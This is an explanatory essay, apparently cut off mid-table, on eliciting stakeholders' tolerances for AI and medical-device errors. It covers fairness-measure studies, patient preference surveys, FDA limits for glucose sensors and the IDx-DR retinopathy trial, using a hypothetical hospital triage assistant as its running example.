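*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people with no background in AI can make these choices. The researchers recruited 30 people and analyzed the answers of 26, excluding four who had judged which data a model should use instead of whether its results were fair. The model in the study classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that explained eight fairness measures in plain words, charts and individual cases. Participants chose which features of applicants to protect, picked or invented a measure for each, and said how far, from 0% to 100%, the result could depart from perfect fairness.

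Twenty-one participants chose gender, 21 chose foreign-worker status, and 20 chose age. AI experts usually check these features in this dataset. But participants chose about six features on average. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, 12 chose the number of dependents, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Each of the 20 available features except the size of the loan was chosen by at least one participant.

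Most participants (20 of 26) used different measures for different features. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular, with 31 of 128 choices. Participants chose it especially for age and telephone, which they thought should make no difference to a loan. For foreign workers, they most often chose equalized odds, because they wanted fair treatment both for people who deserved good credit and for people who did not. Some chose conditional statistical parity for dependents, to compare people in similar circumstances. In 28 cases participants made up their own measure, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, although experts use it often.

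Their thresholds were strict, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign-worker status. Luo and colleagues compare these averages with the 10% that developers often allow and with their own figure of 20%, derived from the four-fifths rule in US law.

It is unclear how reliable these numbers are. Participants ranked their choices by priority, but they gave up nothing by setting a strict threshold. The test data also included only 200 applicants, 55 of them women, so one woman's result could change the women's approval rate by almost 2 points. One or two people could therefore determine whether a model met a 3% tolerance on gender.

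Counterfactual fairness was popular, but the program measured it by changing one feature and leaving everything else as it was. A model that never receives an applicant's gender passes this test automatically, even if it uses job or savings data in a way that leads it to refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Someone who chose the measure to protect women might not be happy with such a model.

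Luo and colleagues say that participants understood the measures, based on participants' comments while they worked. This is weaker evidence than a scored test. Nine participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand. One expected a model that met counterfactual fairness to also meet consistency, which is not true in general.

A study of this size is good for finding concerns that experts have overlooked, such as the telephone number, and it shows that people can work through the choices if they have time and help. It cannot show how common a view is. None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 11% of the population choosing it, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random. Of the 30 recruits, 29 had a university degree and most were under 40.

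The measures people are offered may also affect which one they choose. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment in which participants could choose from only three group measures and tended to stick with one. A hospital could run a study like this to collect complaints, then have patients and staff agree on a measure, for instance by negotiation as in the EARN framework.

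### Asking who should be treated alike

People who find it hard to choose a measure can often say whether two particular people deserve the same treatment. Jung, Kearns and colleagues built a method around such judgments in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2020). A stakeholder sees the records of two people, A and B, and picks one of four answers: treat them alike, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no requirement. The stakeholder does not have to define a group or give a reason.

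Each answer becomes a constraint on the tool. If B should do at least as well as A, then A's chance of a good result may exceed B's by no more than a set margin:

E[h(A)] − E[h(B)] ≤ γ

Here h is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, so E[h(A)] is the probability that the tool gives A a good result. The margin is γ (gamma). "Treat them alike" applies the constraint in both directions.

A nurse at the hospital might compare two messages that describe the same chest pain, one in fluent English and one in broken English, and say the assistant should treat them alike. Suppose the assistant marks the first urgent 95% of the time and the second 80%. The gap is 15 percentage points, so if the margin γ is 10 points, the assistant exceeds it by 5.

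Stakeholders will disagree about some pairs, and a tool may not be able to satisfy everyone. Jung and colleagues therefore add a second tolerance, η (eta), which caps the average excess:

average over the pairs shown of (share of stakeholders who want the constraint × excess over γ) ≤ η

If 60% of the hospital's panel wanted the assistant to treat the two chest-pain messages alike, this constraint would add 0.6 × 5 = 3 points to the sum before averaging. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that stays within both tolerances.

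Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates, who each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said which pairs should get equal predictions. For some students, a slight increase in errors allowed a large reduction in unfairness. For others, the algorithm could do no better than mix the most accurate model with random guesses. The number of pairs a student had picked explained only part of this variation. With γ at 0.3, error rates differed by up to nearly 8 points among students who had each picked about 16 pairs. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, they estimated that about a quarter of them accounted for all the difficulty. A panel could review the pairs behind those constraints and decide whether to keep them.

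The students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues say the students' answers should not guide changes to COMPAS. The study also measured results only on the data used to train the models. Jung and colleagues separately prove that, with enough data, a model's average excess on the sample will be close to its average excess on new pairs. This makes η suitable for a statistical limit, but it protects people only on average, so the assistant could still treat the two people in a particular pair very differently.

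Pairwise constraints also do not require the results to be correct. An assistant that marks every message "can wait" satisfies all the constraints because it treats every pair alike. The hospital would have to combine these constraints with its limit on missed emergencies.

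## Asking people how much failure they would accept

Someone has to set the hospital's 2% limit, as well as tolerances such as the 10-point margin between two similar messages. If the hospital asks patients how many missed emergencies they would accept, many will answer "none", which no assistant or nurse can promise. Health economists get more usable answers by offering people choices in which every option has a drawback. They use these choices to calculate a person's maximum acceptable risk, which is the highest chance of harm the person would accept in exchange for a stated benefit.

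### Questions that reveal a tolerance

In a standard gamble, a person weighs a certain harm against a risk of something worse:

> An illness will keep you in hospital for a month. A drug would cure you today, but it kills some of the people who take it. What is the highest chance of death at which you would still take it?

Suppose a patient answers 1 in 1,000. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, the drug's expected value is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999. The month in hospital must also be worth 0.999 to this patient, so it is a thousandth as bad as death. The hospital could use such answers to compare the harms that follow a missed emergency. If one miss in 50 ends in death and one in five leads to a month in hospital, the deaths contribute 0.02 to the average harm of a miss and the hospital stays only 0.0002. That would be a reason to write a separate, stricter limit for messages about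 life-threatening conditions. The method's weakness is that many people refuse any risk of death to avoid a mild harm, and few have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

The threshold technique starts from the choice that people actually face and changes one number until they switch sides:

> Currently, a nurse reads your message, and you get an answer in three days. Of every 1,000 patients with an urgent message, nurses wrongly tell 10 to wait. The assistant would answer the same day, but it would wrongly tell 30 of every 1,000 to wait. Which do you prefer?

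If the patient prefers the nurse, the interviewer lowers the assistant's misses from 30 to 20 per 1,000. If the patient then accepts the assistant, the interviewer tries 25. A patient who accepts 20 and refuses 25 would tolerate between 10 and 15 more misses per 1,000 than the nurses make now. The method takes only a few questions per person, but it can vary only one harm at a time.

A discrete choice experiment varies several features at once. Each person answers a series of questions like this one:

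| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| You get an answer | The same day | In three days |
| Urgent messages wrongly marked "can wait" | 30 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Non-urgent messages wrongly flagged as urgent | 100 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 |

Nobody has to name a number. An analyst looks at which options people chose over many such questions and estimates how much value each feature adds or removes. In the simplest model,

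probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where V is the total value of an option. Suppose a same-day answer adds 0.9 to V, and each additional miss per 1,000 subtracts 0.09. Assistant A gains 0.9 for speed and loses 1.8 for its 20 extra misses, so the model predicts that about 29% of people would choose it.

The maximum acceptable risk is the number of extra misses that exactly cancels the benefit:

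maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit / value lost per unit of risk = 0.9 / 0.09 = 10 extra misses per 1,000.

This figure of 10 in 1,000 is an increase over the present risk. The nurses already miss 10 in 1,000, so patients would accept 20 in 1,000 from the assistant, which is the hospital's 2% limit. Setting the limit at the increase alone, 1%, would make it twice as strict as the patients' choices imply.

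The division also assumes that every additional miss matters equally. That may hold between 10 and 30 misses per 1,000, the range in the question, but the answers don't show whether it holds at 200. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, generally does not accept extrapolation beyond the levels in a study, according to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*.

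### The exchange rate between two errors

These questions set missed emergencies against speed. Patients also have to weigh them against needless alarms, since the assistant can usually reduce one kind of error by making more of the other. The hospital can ask about this directly:

> To avoid missing one emergency, how many patients who turn out not to need urgent care should the hospital be willing to call in the same day?

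Suppose the patients settle on 20, so that one missed emergency counts as much as 20 needless urgent referrals. If a message has probability p of being urgent, leaving it unflagged costs 20p on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is the better choice when

20p ≥ 1 − p, which is the same as p ≥ 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The assistant should therefore flag any message with at least a 1 in 21 chance of being urgent. Among 21 messages at this cutoff, one is urgent and 20 are not, which is the ratio the patients accepted. The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated.

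The exchange rate determines where the assistant should draw the line, but the number of emergencies it then misses depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose 1,000 messages, 80 of them urgent, fall into five groups:

| Chance that a message is urgent | Messages | Urgent ones | Needless referrals per emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 7.5% | 80 | 6 | 12 |
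| 0.5% | 200 | 1 | 199 |
| 0.2% | 600 | 1 | 599 |

At 20 to 1, the assistant flags the first three groups and misses 2 of the 80 urgent messages, or 2.5%, which exceeds the hospital's 2% limit. To get below 2%, it would also have to flag messages from the fourth group, at 199 needless referrals for each urgent message caught. Patients who want both a 2% limit and a 20 to 1 exchange rate need a better assistant than this one. They can wait for one, accept more referrals or loosen the limit, but they should see a table like this before they settle on either number.

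The hospital also needs to word the exchange rate carefully, because the 20 applies to the last messages flagged, and the average over all flagged messages is much lower. Here the assistant makes 122 needless referrals and catches 78 emergencies, which is fewer than two needless referrals per emergency. If the hospital wrote "at most 20 needless referrals per emergency caught" into the limit, an assistant that flagged every message would pass, with 920 needless referrals for 80 emergencies.

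### Finding the rate from comparisons

Few people can say offhand whether their exchange rate is 20 or 50. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced metric elicitation, a way to find this rate without asking for a number. A person sees the errors two systems make and picks the better system.

A patient could start from the assistant above, which misses 2 emergencies and makes 122 needless referrals per 1,000 messages, and decide whether to swap it for an alternative:

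| Alternative | Patient's choice | Referrals that one avoided miss is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 misses, 48 needless referrals | Keep the original | More than 12 |
| 1 miss, 172 needless referrals | Keep the original | Fewer than 50 |
| 1 miss, 147 needless referrals | Keep the original | Fewer than 25 |
| 1 miss, 139 needless referrals | Swap | More than 17 |

Four answers put this patient's exchange rate between 17 and 25. Each comparison cuts the remaining range roughly in half, so a few more questions would make the estimate much more precise. Hiranandani and colleagues proved this for weights of this kind, and showed that the method can still work when some answers are inconsistent.

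Most of the evidence for the method comes from proofs and from simulations in which a program answers in place of a person. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built a web interface and ran the first user study, on a yes-or-no classification task, to examine the earlier work's assumption that people find it easiest to compare systems by their counts of right and wrong answers. One early study can't settle whether that assumption holds for patients and emergencies. The hospital can run its own check by holding back a few pairs, predicting each patient's choice from the estimated rate, and counting how often the prediction is right.

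### The obesity survey and the Maestro approval

In 2015, FDA used a survey of this kind for the first time in approving a new device. FDA and RTI Health Solutions, a research company, had surveyed 540 adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) describes the design. The participants came from an online panel representing a cross section of the US population, and the researchers sampled them by body mass index so that the estimates would be precise for both heavier and lighter patients. The choices covered benefits (how much weight a person loses, for how long, and whether related illnesses improve), risks (death, side effects and hospital stays), and the type of surgery and diet.

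From the answers, the researchers calculated the smallest weight loss that would justify a given risk, and the highest risk of death people would accept for a given weight loss. For a device with a 0.01% (1 in 10,000) risk of death, a risk-tolerant person would want to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years. More cautious people would want a larger benefit, though RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision* attributes the 10% figure simply to "a patient".

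FDA was considering the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that blocks signals in the vagus nerve, which runs between the brain and the stomach. In its main trial, researchers assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces FDA's summary of the evidence, which includes the results. "Excess weight" is the weight a person carries beyond what would give them a BMI of 25.

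| What the trial had to show after 12 months | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Device group loses at least 10 percentage points more of its excess weight than the sham group | 8.5 points more (95% interval 3.1 to 13.9) | No |
| At least 55% of the device group lose a fifth of their excess weight | 52.5% | No |
| At least 45% of the device group lose a quarter of it | 38.3% | No |
| Fewer than 15% of the device group have a serious adverse event related to the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7% (95% interval 1.4% to 7.9%) | Yes |

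FDA approved the device anyway. The Hospitalist reports that the agency cited its advisory panel's recommendation, the trial results, and the survey, which found that a group of patients would accept the risks for the weight loss they could expect. Nobody outside the agency can tell how much the survey mattered. RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* concedes this, although RTI helped run the survey.

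The survey's headline figure only partly supports the device. The device group lost 24.4% of excess weight, which at the participants' average BMI of 40.9 is about 9.5% of body weight, close to the 10% that a risk-tolerant person would want. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device added only about 3%, and the trial's main results covered one year instead of five. The trial was also far too small to confirm a 0.01% risk of death. None of the 157 people who received the working device died, but the upper 95% bound on the risk is about 1.9%, almost 200 times the 0.01% risk.

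Anyone who uses a survey to set an enforceable limit should finish the survey before the test begins. In the Maestro trial, the 10-point margin reflected what the trial's designers considered clinically meaningful, and the patients' views helped the device after it had missed that margin. If the hospital allowed this, a vendor whose assistant failed the test could commission a survey showing that patients would accept a 3% miss rate. A maker of ear tubes for children surveyed parents first and used the results to choose the main measure of effectiveness for its clinical trial, Hogan Lovells reports.

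### What FDA asks of such surveys now

FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) replaced the agency's 2016 guidance in March and extends the use of preference studies from approval decisions to the whole life of a device, including enforcement. Companies still don't have to submit such studies, and the guidance binds neither them nor the agency. FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026), issued in February, is a draft that the agency prepared with the international body that harmonizes drug rules.

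An appendix to the new device guidance explains discrete choice experiments, the threshold technique and swing weighting, in which people rate how much it matters to move each feature from its worst level to its best. FDA warns that a study may carry little weight if it omits an important benefit or risk, and wants companies to leave out matters irrelevant to its decision, such as cost. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) reports that people who take a survey on their own should first go through a tutorial and a quiz. These methods and precautions would also suit a survey on AI. For example, a vendor that asked patients about faster answers and needless referrals, but left out missed emergencies, would get a very high tolerance for error.

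One example in the guidance closely resembles the hospital's decision to let an assistant do a nurse's work. A company wanted FDA to let patients use its dialysis machine at home without a caregiver present, although home dialysis carries rare but serious risks. The company ran a threshold technique study with 142 patients, and FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* confirms that the results informed the agency's decision to allow solo use. But the guidance includes only this case and the ear tubes, and Hogan Lovells says FDA has a limited record of relying on such studies.

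### Whether two methods give the same number

If people's tolerance for failure depended on the method used to measure it, a vendor could pick the method that gave the most lenient limit. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, tested whether it does by giving 249 people both a discrete choice experiment and a threshold exercise. The questions concerned devices for reopening blocked arteries in the limbs. Some devices made a repeat procedure less likely but raised the risk of dying within five years from a baseline of 8%.

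On average, people accepted an increase of 13.0 percentage points in the choice experiment and 13.8 in the threshold exercise. The order of the exercises affected the answers, but the averages were also close when the researchers compared only the exercise each person did first (14.3 and 13.7 points). Individuals' results agreed much less, and 48.2% of people had two results that differed by more than 2 points.

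The averages seem reliable enough to base a limit on, but individual answers are much less reliable. An earlier comparison by Veldwijk and co-authors also found that the two methods gave similar maximum acceptable risks. They recommend choice experiments for studying several risks of differing severity, and the threshold technique for measuring how much tolerance varies within a fairly small group. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* that direct comparisons of methods are still scarce.

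The two methods can agree even if people's choices don't reflect what they want. A person who accepts a 13-point increase from 8% accepts a 21% chance of dying within five years in return for fewer repeat procedures. Some patients may dread another procedure that much. Others may have paid little attention to the numbers and would make the same mistake in both exercises.

### How the wording changes the answer

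Even professionals can judge the same risk differently when it is worded differently. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The frequency wording may have made them picture actual victims.

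People's answers also depend on whether a question mentions the good or the bad outcome. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA cited an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die.

FDA did not name a best format in that guidance. It recommended showing a risk in several ways at once, giving both the good and the bad outcome, using the same denominator throughout, and avoiding decimals and words such as "low". It also preferred absolute risks, because "twice the risk" could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 0.001% to 0.002%. The hospital's question could then read:

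> Of every 100 patients with an urgent message, the assistant would tell 2 to wait and would correctly flag 98. In this hospital, it would tell about 80 patients with urgent messages to wait each year.

Very small probabilities are harder to present. A picture of 100 people can show a 2% risk, but a 0.01% risk needs a picture of 10,000. People may also treat both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 as "hardly ever". A researcher can check for this by giving half of the participants one number and the rest the other. If both halves respond alike, their answers can't justify choosing one of these limits over the other.

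People also tend to demand more of machines than of other people. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. They tolerated self-driving cars as readily as human drivers only if the cars were four to five times as safe. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reported three studies with 4,566 participants and traced the high demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A patient who is overconfident about recognizing an emergency without help could similarly demand too much of the assistant.

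Holding machines to a stricter standard than people can lead to more deaths. Suppose patients insist that the assistant miss no more than 0.5% of urgent messages, although the nurses miss 1%. The hospital would have to reject an assistant that misses 0.8%. If the hospital receives 4,000 urgent messages a year, its nurses would miss 40 of them, whereas the assistant would miss 32.

People also have good reasons to be stricter with a machine. An assistant can repeat one mistake with every patient who has the same condition, as ChatGPT Health did with a severe asthma attack, while nurses' mistakes vary more from one nurse to the next. Patients can question a nurse, and a hospital can retrain or dismiss one. The hospital could ask half of the participants about nurses and ask the other half the same question about the assistant. If the answers differ, the patients can discuss whether their reasons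 justify the gap.

### Turning many answers into one limit

A survey produces many tolerances, but a limit needs one. The choice of rule for reducing them to one can matter more than the choice of method, as the answers in a small study of fairness show. In *EARN Fairness* (short for explain, ask, review and negotiate), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people aged 18 to 47, none with AI training, how a model that rates loan applicants should treat different groups. Each participant spent an hour with a program that explained eight fairness measures, and each ranked their three favorites and said how large a gap between groups they would tolerate.

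The average tolerated gap was 9.28 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.51. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 30 points. Different rules turn these 18 answers into very different limits:

| Rule | Limit on the gap | Participants who would find it too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.28 points | 9 of 18 |
| Median | 9 points | 9 of 18 |
| Highest limit that at least 80% accept | 5 points | 3 of 18 |
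| Strictest answer | 0 points | None |

The mean and the median are almost equal here, but the median is harder to manipulate. If the most lenient participant had answered 100 instead of 30, the mean would have risen to about 13 and the median would have stayed at 9. Both rules set a limit that half of the group considers too loose, so a hospital that wants broad consent might prefer the 80% rule.

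Adopting the strictest answer gives one person control of the limit. Two of the 18 participants answered zero, and no finite test can show that a gap is exactly zero, so in practice the rule would ban the model. This rule also depends entirely on individual answers, which Sutphin and colleagues found to be unreliable. If a hospital asked more people, someone would be more likely to misread the question or choose an extreme number, and the limit could only get stricter.

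Giving the most exposed group a veto avoids some of these problems. The hospital could calculate a separate median for each group of patients and adopt the strictest. If patients over 65 would accept a miss rate of 1% and younger patients 3%, the limit would be 1%. The argument for this rule is that people who bear most of the harm should not be outvoted by people who mostly enjoy the faster answers. Older patients send a third of all messages but half of the urgent ones, so they have more to lose. They may also have more to gain if the assistant gets emergencies to a doctor sooner, so they need to know how long the hospital would have to go without an assistant if they insist on 1%.

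Sometimes people don't need to agree. In its 2016 guidance, FDA said it could approve a device for only those patients for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, and that preference studies could help identify them. The hospital could similarly let each patient choose between the assistant and a nurse. This works as long as one patient's choice doesn't harm another. If the assistant's needless referrals filled the clinic, patients who had chosen the nurse would wait longer too.

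### How three teams reached agreement

Unlike votes and medians, negotiation gives people a chance to change their minds. After the individual sessions, Luo and colleagues formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences into different teams. Each team had an hour to agree on a fairness measure. The researchers did not intervene, and every member had to approve the result.

The participants' initial rankings differed widely. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity, a group measure, first. Six put counterfactual fairness first and five put consistency first, both of which are individual measures (two people ranked these equal first). Nobody ranked demographic parity first, and nobody chose it in the same researchers' later study either.

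Team 1 worked by majority vote. It dropped the least popular measures and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member objected that evening out results across groups could favor one of two applicants with identical finances. Another replied that only a selfish person would look at individuals alone. The team agreed to check groups with conditional statistical parity first, then use counterfactual fairness when an applicant complained.

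Team 2 asked each member to explain their ranking, and nobody changed their mind. A vote then failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. One member proposed combining a measure for groups with one for individuals, and the team ended up with conditional statistical parity followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency.

One member of Team 3 did not attend, and two of the remaining five did most of the talking in the team's debate. The team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, and agreed that the group check must cover at least age and gender.

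All three teams thus reached agreement by combining measures instead of giving one up. This is encouraging, but combining was easy because the teams didn't have to accept any trade-offs. They did not find out whether a model could meet all their measures at once, or how many more loan decisions it would get wrong. They also negotiated which measures to use, but not how large a gap to allow, so the study does not show that a group can agree on a number. Numbers may be easier in one respect, since people who want 2% and 4% can settle on 3%. But they can't compromise by adopting both limits, because any model that meets the 2% limit also meets the 4% limit.

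The researchers considered giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, against 23 for consistency and 21 for counterfactual fairness. Team 3's discussion led to a different order. A points system is quicker than discussion and gives quiet members as much influence as talkative ones, but it can't produce a solution that nobody listed, such as Team 1's second check for people who complain.

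The hospital could sensibly collect private answers first, show the group how they are spread, and let people discuss their reasons before a final private vote. Answering privately protects people who would otherwise give way to a confident speaker. The hospital should also announce in advance how it will settle a deadlock, for example by taking the median of the final votes, because a member who knows that deadlock means no assistant at all can hold out for whatever they want.

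### Who has to be in the room

All 18 participants in the EARN study were people a lender might assess. No bank, regulator or loan officer took part, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. It is easier for people with similar interests to agree than for people who suffer from an error to agree with those who pay to prevent it.

The hospital needs to ask people affected by each kind of error. Patients who have had emergencies know how much harm a missed message can do, while patients who rarely write may mind needless referrals more. Nurses would have to deal with the false alarms. Relatives often write for people who can't, and in its 2016 guidance FDA was willing to consider the views of caregivers and health professionals as well as patients. Some of the people at greatest risk, such as those who write in a second language, are never comfortable using the messaging system, so an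 invitation sent through it would not reach them. The hospital would have to find them through clinics or community groups.

The vendor should be present to answer questions about what the assistant can do, and a statistician should be present to explain what testing each limit would require. Neither should vote on the acceptable rate, because the vendor profits from a loose limit and the statistician's training gives no special insight into how bad a missed emergency is.

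A dozen people in a room can discuss their reasons, but they are too few to represent thousands of patients. The EARN participants' median was 9 points, but even if they had been a random sample, the population median could have been anywhere from 5 to 10, at about 95% confidence. A hospital could therefore survey several hundred patients, including enough from each important group to calculate separate medians, and have a smaller panel interpret the results. AI companies have mostly set their own limits for catastrophic harm without consulting the public through surveys or panels.

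Panel members also need enough time and support to understand the questions. Eight of the 18 EARN participants found the program mentally demanding, even with a researcher present and a video tutorial beforehand. The hospital should pay people for their time, test the questions on a few patients first and include a short comprehension quiz. It should report the results with and without those who failed, because excluding them could remove the older or less educated patients whom the limit is supposed to protect.

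## How medical device rules word a limit

Once patients have agreed on a number, someone has to write it as a limit that the vendor and the tester will interpret the same way. Two FDA decisions from 2018 show how much the wording matters. FDA's rule for glucose sensors sets a pass mark for most kinds of error, but its rule for AI systems that diagnose eye disease sets none, and the trial behind the eye disease rule is easy to misread.

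### The glucose monitor rule

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear on their skin. Integrated monitors also send their readings to other devices, such as pumps that adjust insulin automatically. FDA put the first one, the Dexcom G6, in its own device category in March 2018, and FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) wrote the conditions into federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355. Testers take blood samples from adults who wear the sensor and compare its readings with a laboratory's measurements. The main limits are:

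| Sensor reading | Small errors | Large errors | Banned outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL | True glucose above 180 |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | – |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | True glucose below 70 |

Each percentage applies to the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound, not to the share observed in testing. The hospital's limit uses an upper bound because it counts failures, whereas the FDA counts successes.

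FDA's order doesn't explain the numbers, but they fit the harm each error can do. Suppose the sensor reads 60, a level at which the wearer would normally eat sugar. The sugar does little harm if the true value is 80, but if it is 200, the wearer's glucose is already too high, and an automatic pump may also cut the insulin they need. The opposite error is worse, because a pump that receives a reading of 200 may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

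The 85% limit alone would let up to 15% of low readings be wrong by any amount, and the 98% limit alone would let every low reading be off by 35 mg/dL. Requiring 98% of low readings to be within 15 mg/dL would close both gaps, but it might keep every available sensor off the market to prevent errors that rarely hurt anyone.

FDA sets separate accuracy requirements for each glucose range because an overall figure can hide failures where they matter most. If 5% of readings are low, a sensor could get all of them wrong and 93% of the others right, and still be right 88% of the time. That would meet the rule's one overall limit, which requires more than 87% of readings to be within 20% of the true value. Separate ranges also let FDA use a percentage margin in some ranges and a fixed one in others. At a true glucose of 50 mg/dL, a 15% margin would be only 7.5 mg/dL, so the rule uses a fixed margin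 for low readings. The rule is most lenient in the middle range, where someone with a reading of 120 would probably do the same thing if the true value were 105 or 140.

### Where the wording is weaker

The ranges refer to the glucose level the sensor shows, not the wearer's true glucose. The limits for low readings therefore address whether a wearer can trust a low reading, but not whether the sensor will detect an actual low. Detection has to be measured as a percentage of actual lows rather than of low readings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a later sensor, Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3, gives both figures. Among adults' readings below 70 mg/dL, 88.1% were within 15 mg/dL of the true value. With the alarm set at 70, the sensor missed 11% of low-glucose events. The rule requires companies to disclose missed alerts on the label but sets no maximum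 for them.

The outright bans have no confidence level, so they limit the errors seen in the test, not the true error rate. The Libre 3 study included 3,667 low readings from adults. Even if all the readings were independent, finding no banned error among them would show only that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,200. A ban also penalizes thorough testing. If a sensor makes a banned error in 1 of every 10,000 low readings, a company has about a 10% chance of failing if it collects 1,000 such readings and a 63% chance if it collects 10,000. A limit on a confidence bound has the opposite effect, because more data brings the bound closer to the true rate and helps a good sensor pass.

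One sentence in the rule is ambiguous even though it contains a number. It allows "no more than 1 percent" of readings to show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, but doesn't make clear what the 1% is a share of. FDA's figures for the Libre 3 imply that this error happened three or four times in adults. That is about 0.02% of all readings and 0.2% of the readings that showed a rise this fast, but roughly 1% of the readings taken while glucose was really falling that fast. If the limit applies to that last group, a single reading could decide whether the sensor passed.

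The numbers also apply only to adults. For children, the company must show "similar accuracy" that FDA finds acceptable, or justify not collecting data. The Libre 3 results for low readings show how much this matters:

| Readings below 70 mg/dL | Adult limit for the lower bound | Adults | Children aged 6 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 mg/dL | Above 85% | 88.1% (bound 86.2%) | 82.3% (bound 77.5%) |
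| Within 40 mg/dL | Above 98% | 99.2% (bound 98.9%) | 98.1% (bound 96.8%) |

The children's results would have failed both adult limits, yet FDA cleared the sensor for everyone aged 4 and over. The agency may have had good reasons, since the alternative for many children is pricking a finger several times a day. But parents who read only the adult limits would expect more protection than their children get.

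### What a sensor loses by failing

FDA places a new type of device in class III, its strictest class, unless it decides otherwise, and class III devices need premarket approval. For a class II device, the company can usually take a less burdensome route and show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A sensor belongs to the integrated class II category only if it meets all the special controls, including the limits above. A sensor that fails any of them automatically goes back to class III.

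The penalty works without a court or a fine. If an unusual product fails a limit but has other advantages, the company can still apply for premarket approval and argue its case.

FDA doesn't always set a numerical limit. In August 2026 it created a category for sensors that measure both glucose and ketones, acids that can build up dangerously in people with diabetes. The order, reproduced in Innolitics' *Libre Duo 10 Day Continuous Dual Glucose Ketone Monitoring System*, repeats the glucose limits word for word. For ketones, it bans two extreme errors but otherwise requires only "clinically acceptable agreement, as determined by FDA". A competitor can work out from its own data whether its glucose readings pass, but has to ask FDA about its ketone readings.

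### The IDx-DR trial and its two pass marks

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a reading center, who did not see the system's answers, found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of the 819 patients with complete results. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, with a lower 97.5% confidence bound of 81.1%.

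The published summary gives the system's sensitivity, after a small statistical adjustment, as "87.2%" followed by "(>85%)". The trial's results are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 81%, so they don't show that the system catches more than 85% of cases, though a reader of the summary would naturally conclude that they do. At 81%, the system would miss about 190 of every 1,000 people with the disease, whereas ">85%" implies fewer than 150.

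The system passed because the trial tested it against a lower figure. The null hypothesis, which the data had to rule out, was a sensitivity below 75%, and 81.1% is well above that. The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, which Abràmoff and colleagues say reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls 85% a performance threshold and does not mention 75%.

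These are three different limits that a careless drafter could describe as "85% sensitivity":

| Wording | Cases to find, out of 198 | IDx-DR (173) | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 80% | Chance if it is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed sensitivity above 85% | 169 | Passes | About 3% | About 49% |
| Lower 97.5% bound above 75%, with 85% as the planning goal | About 161 | Passes | About 36% | About 94% |
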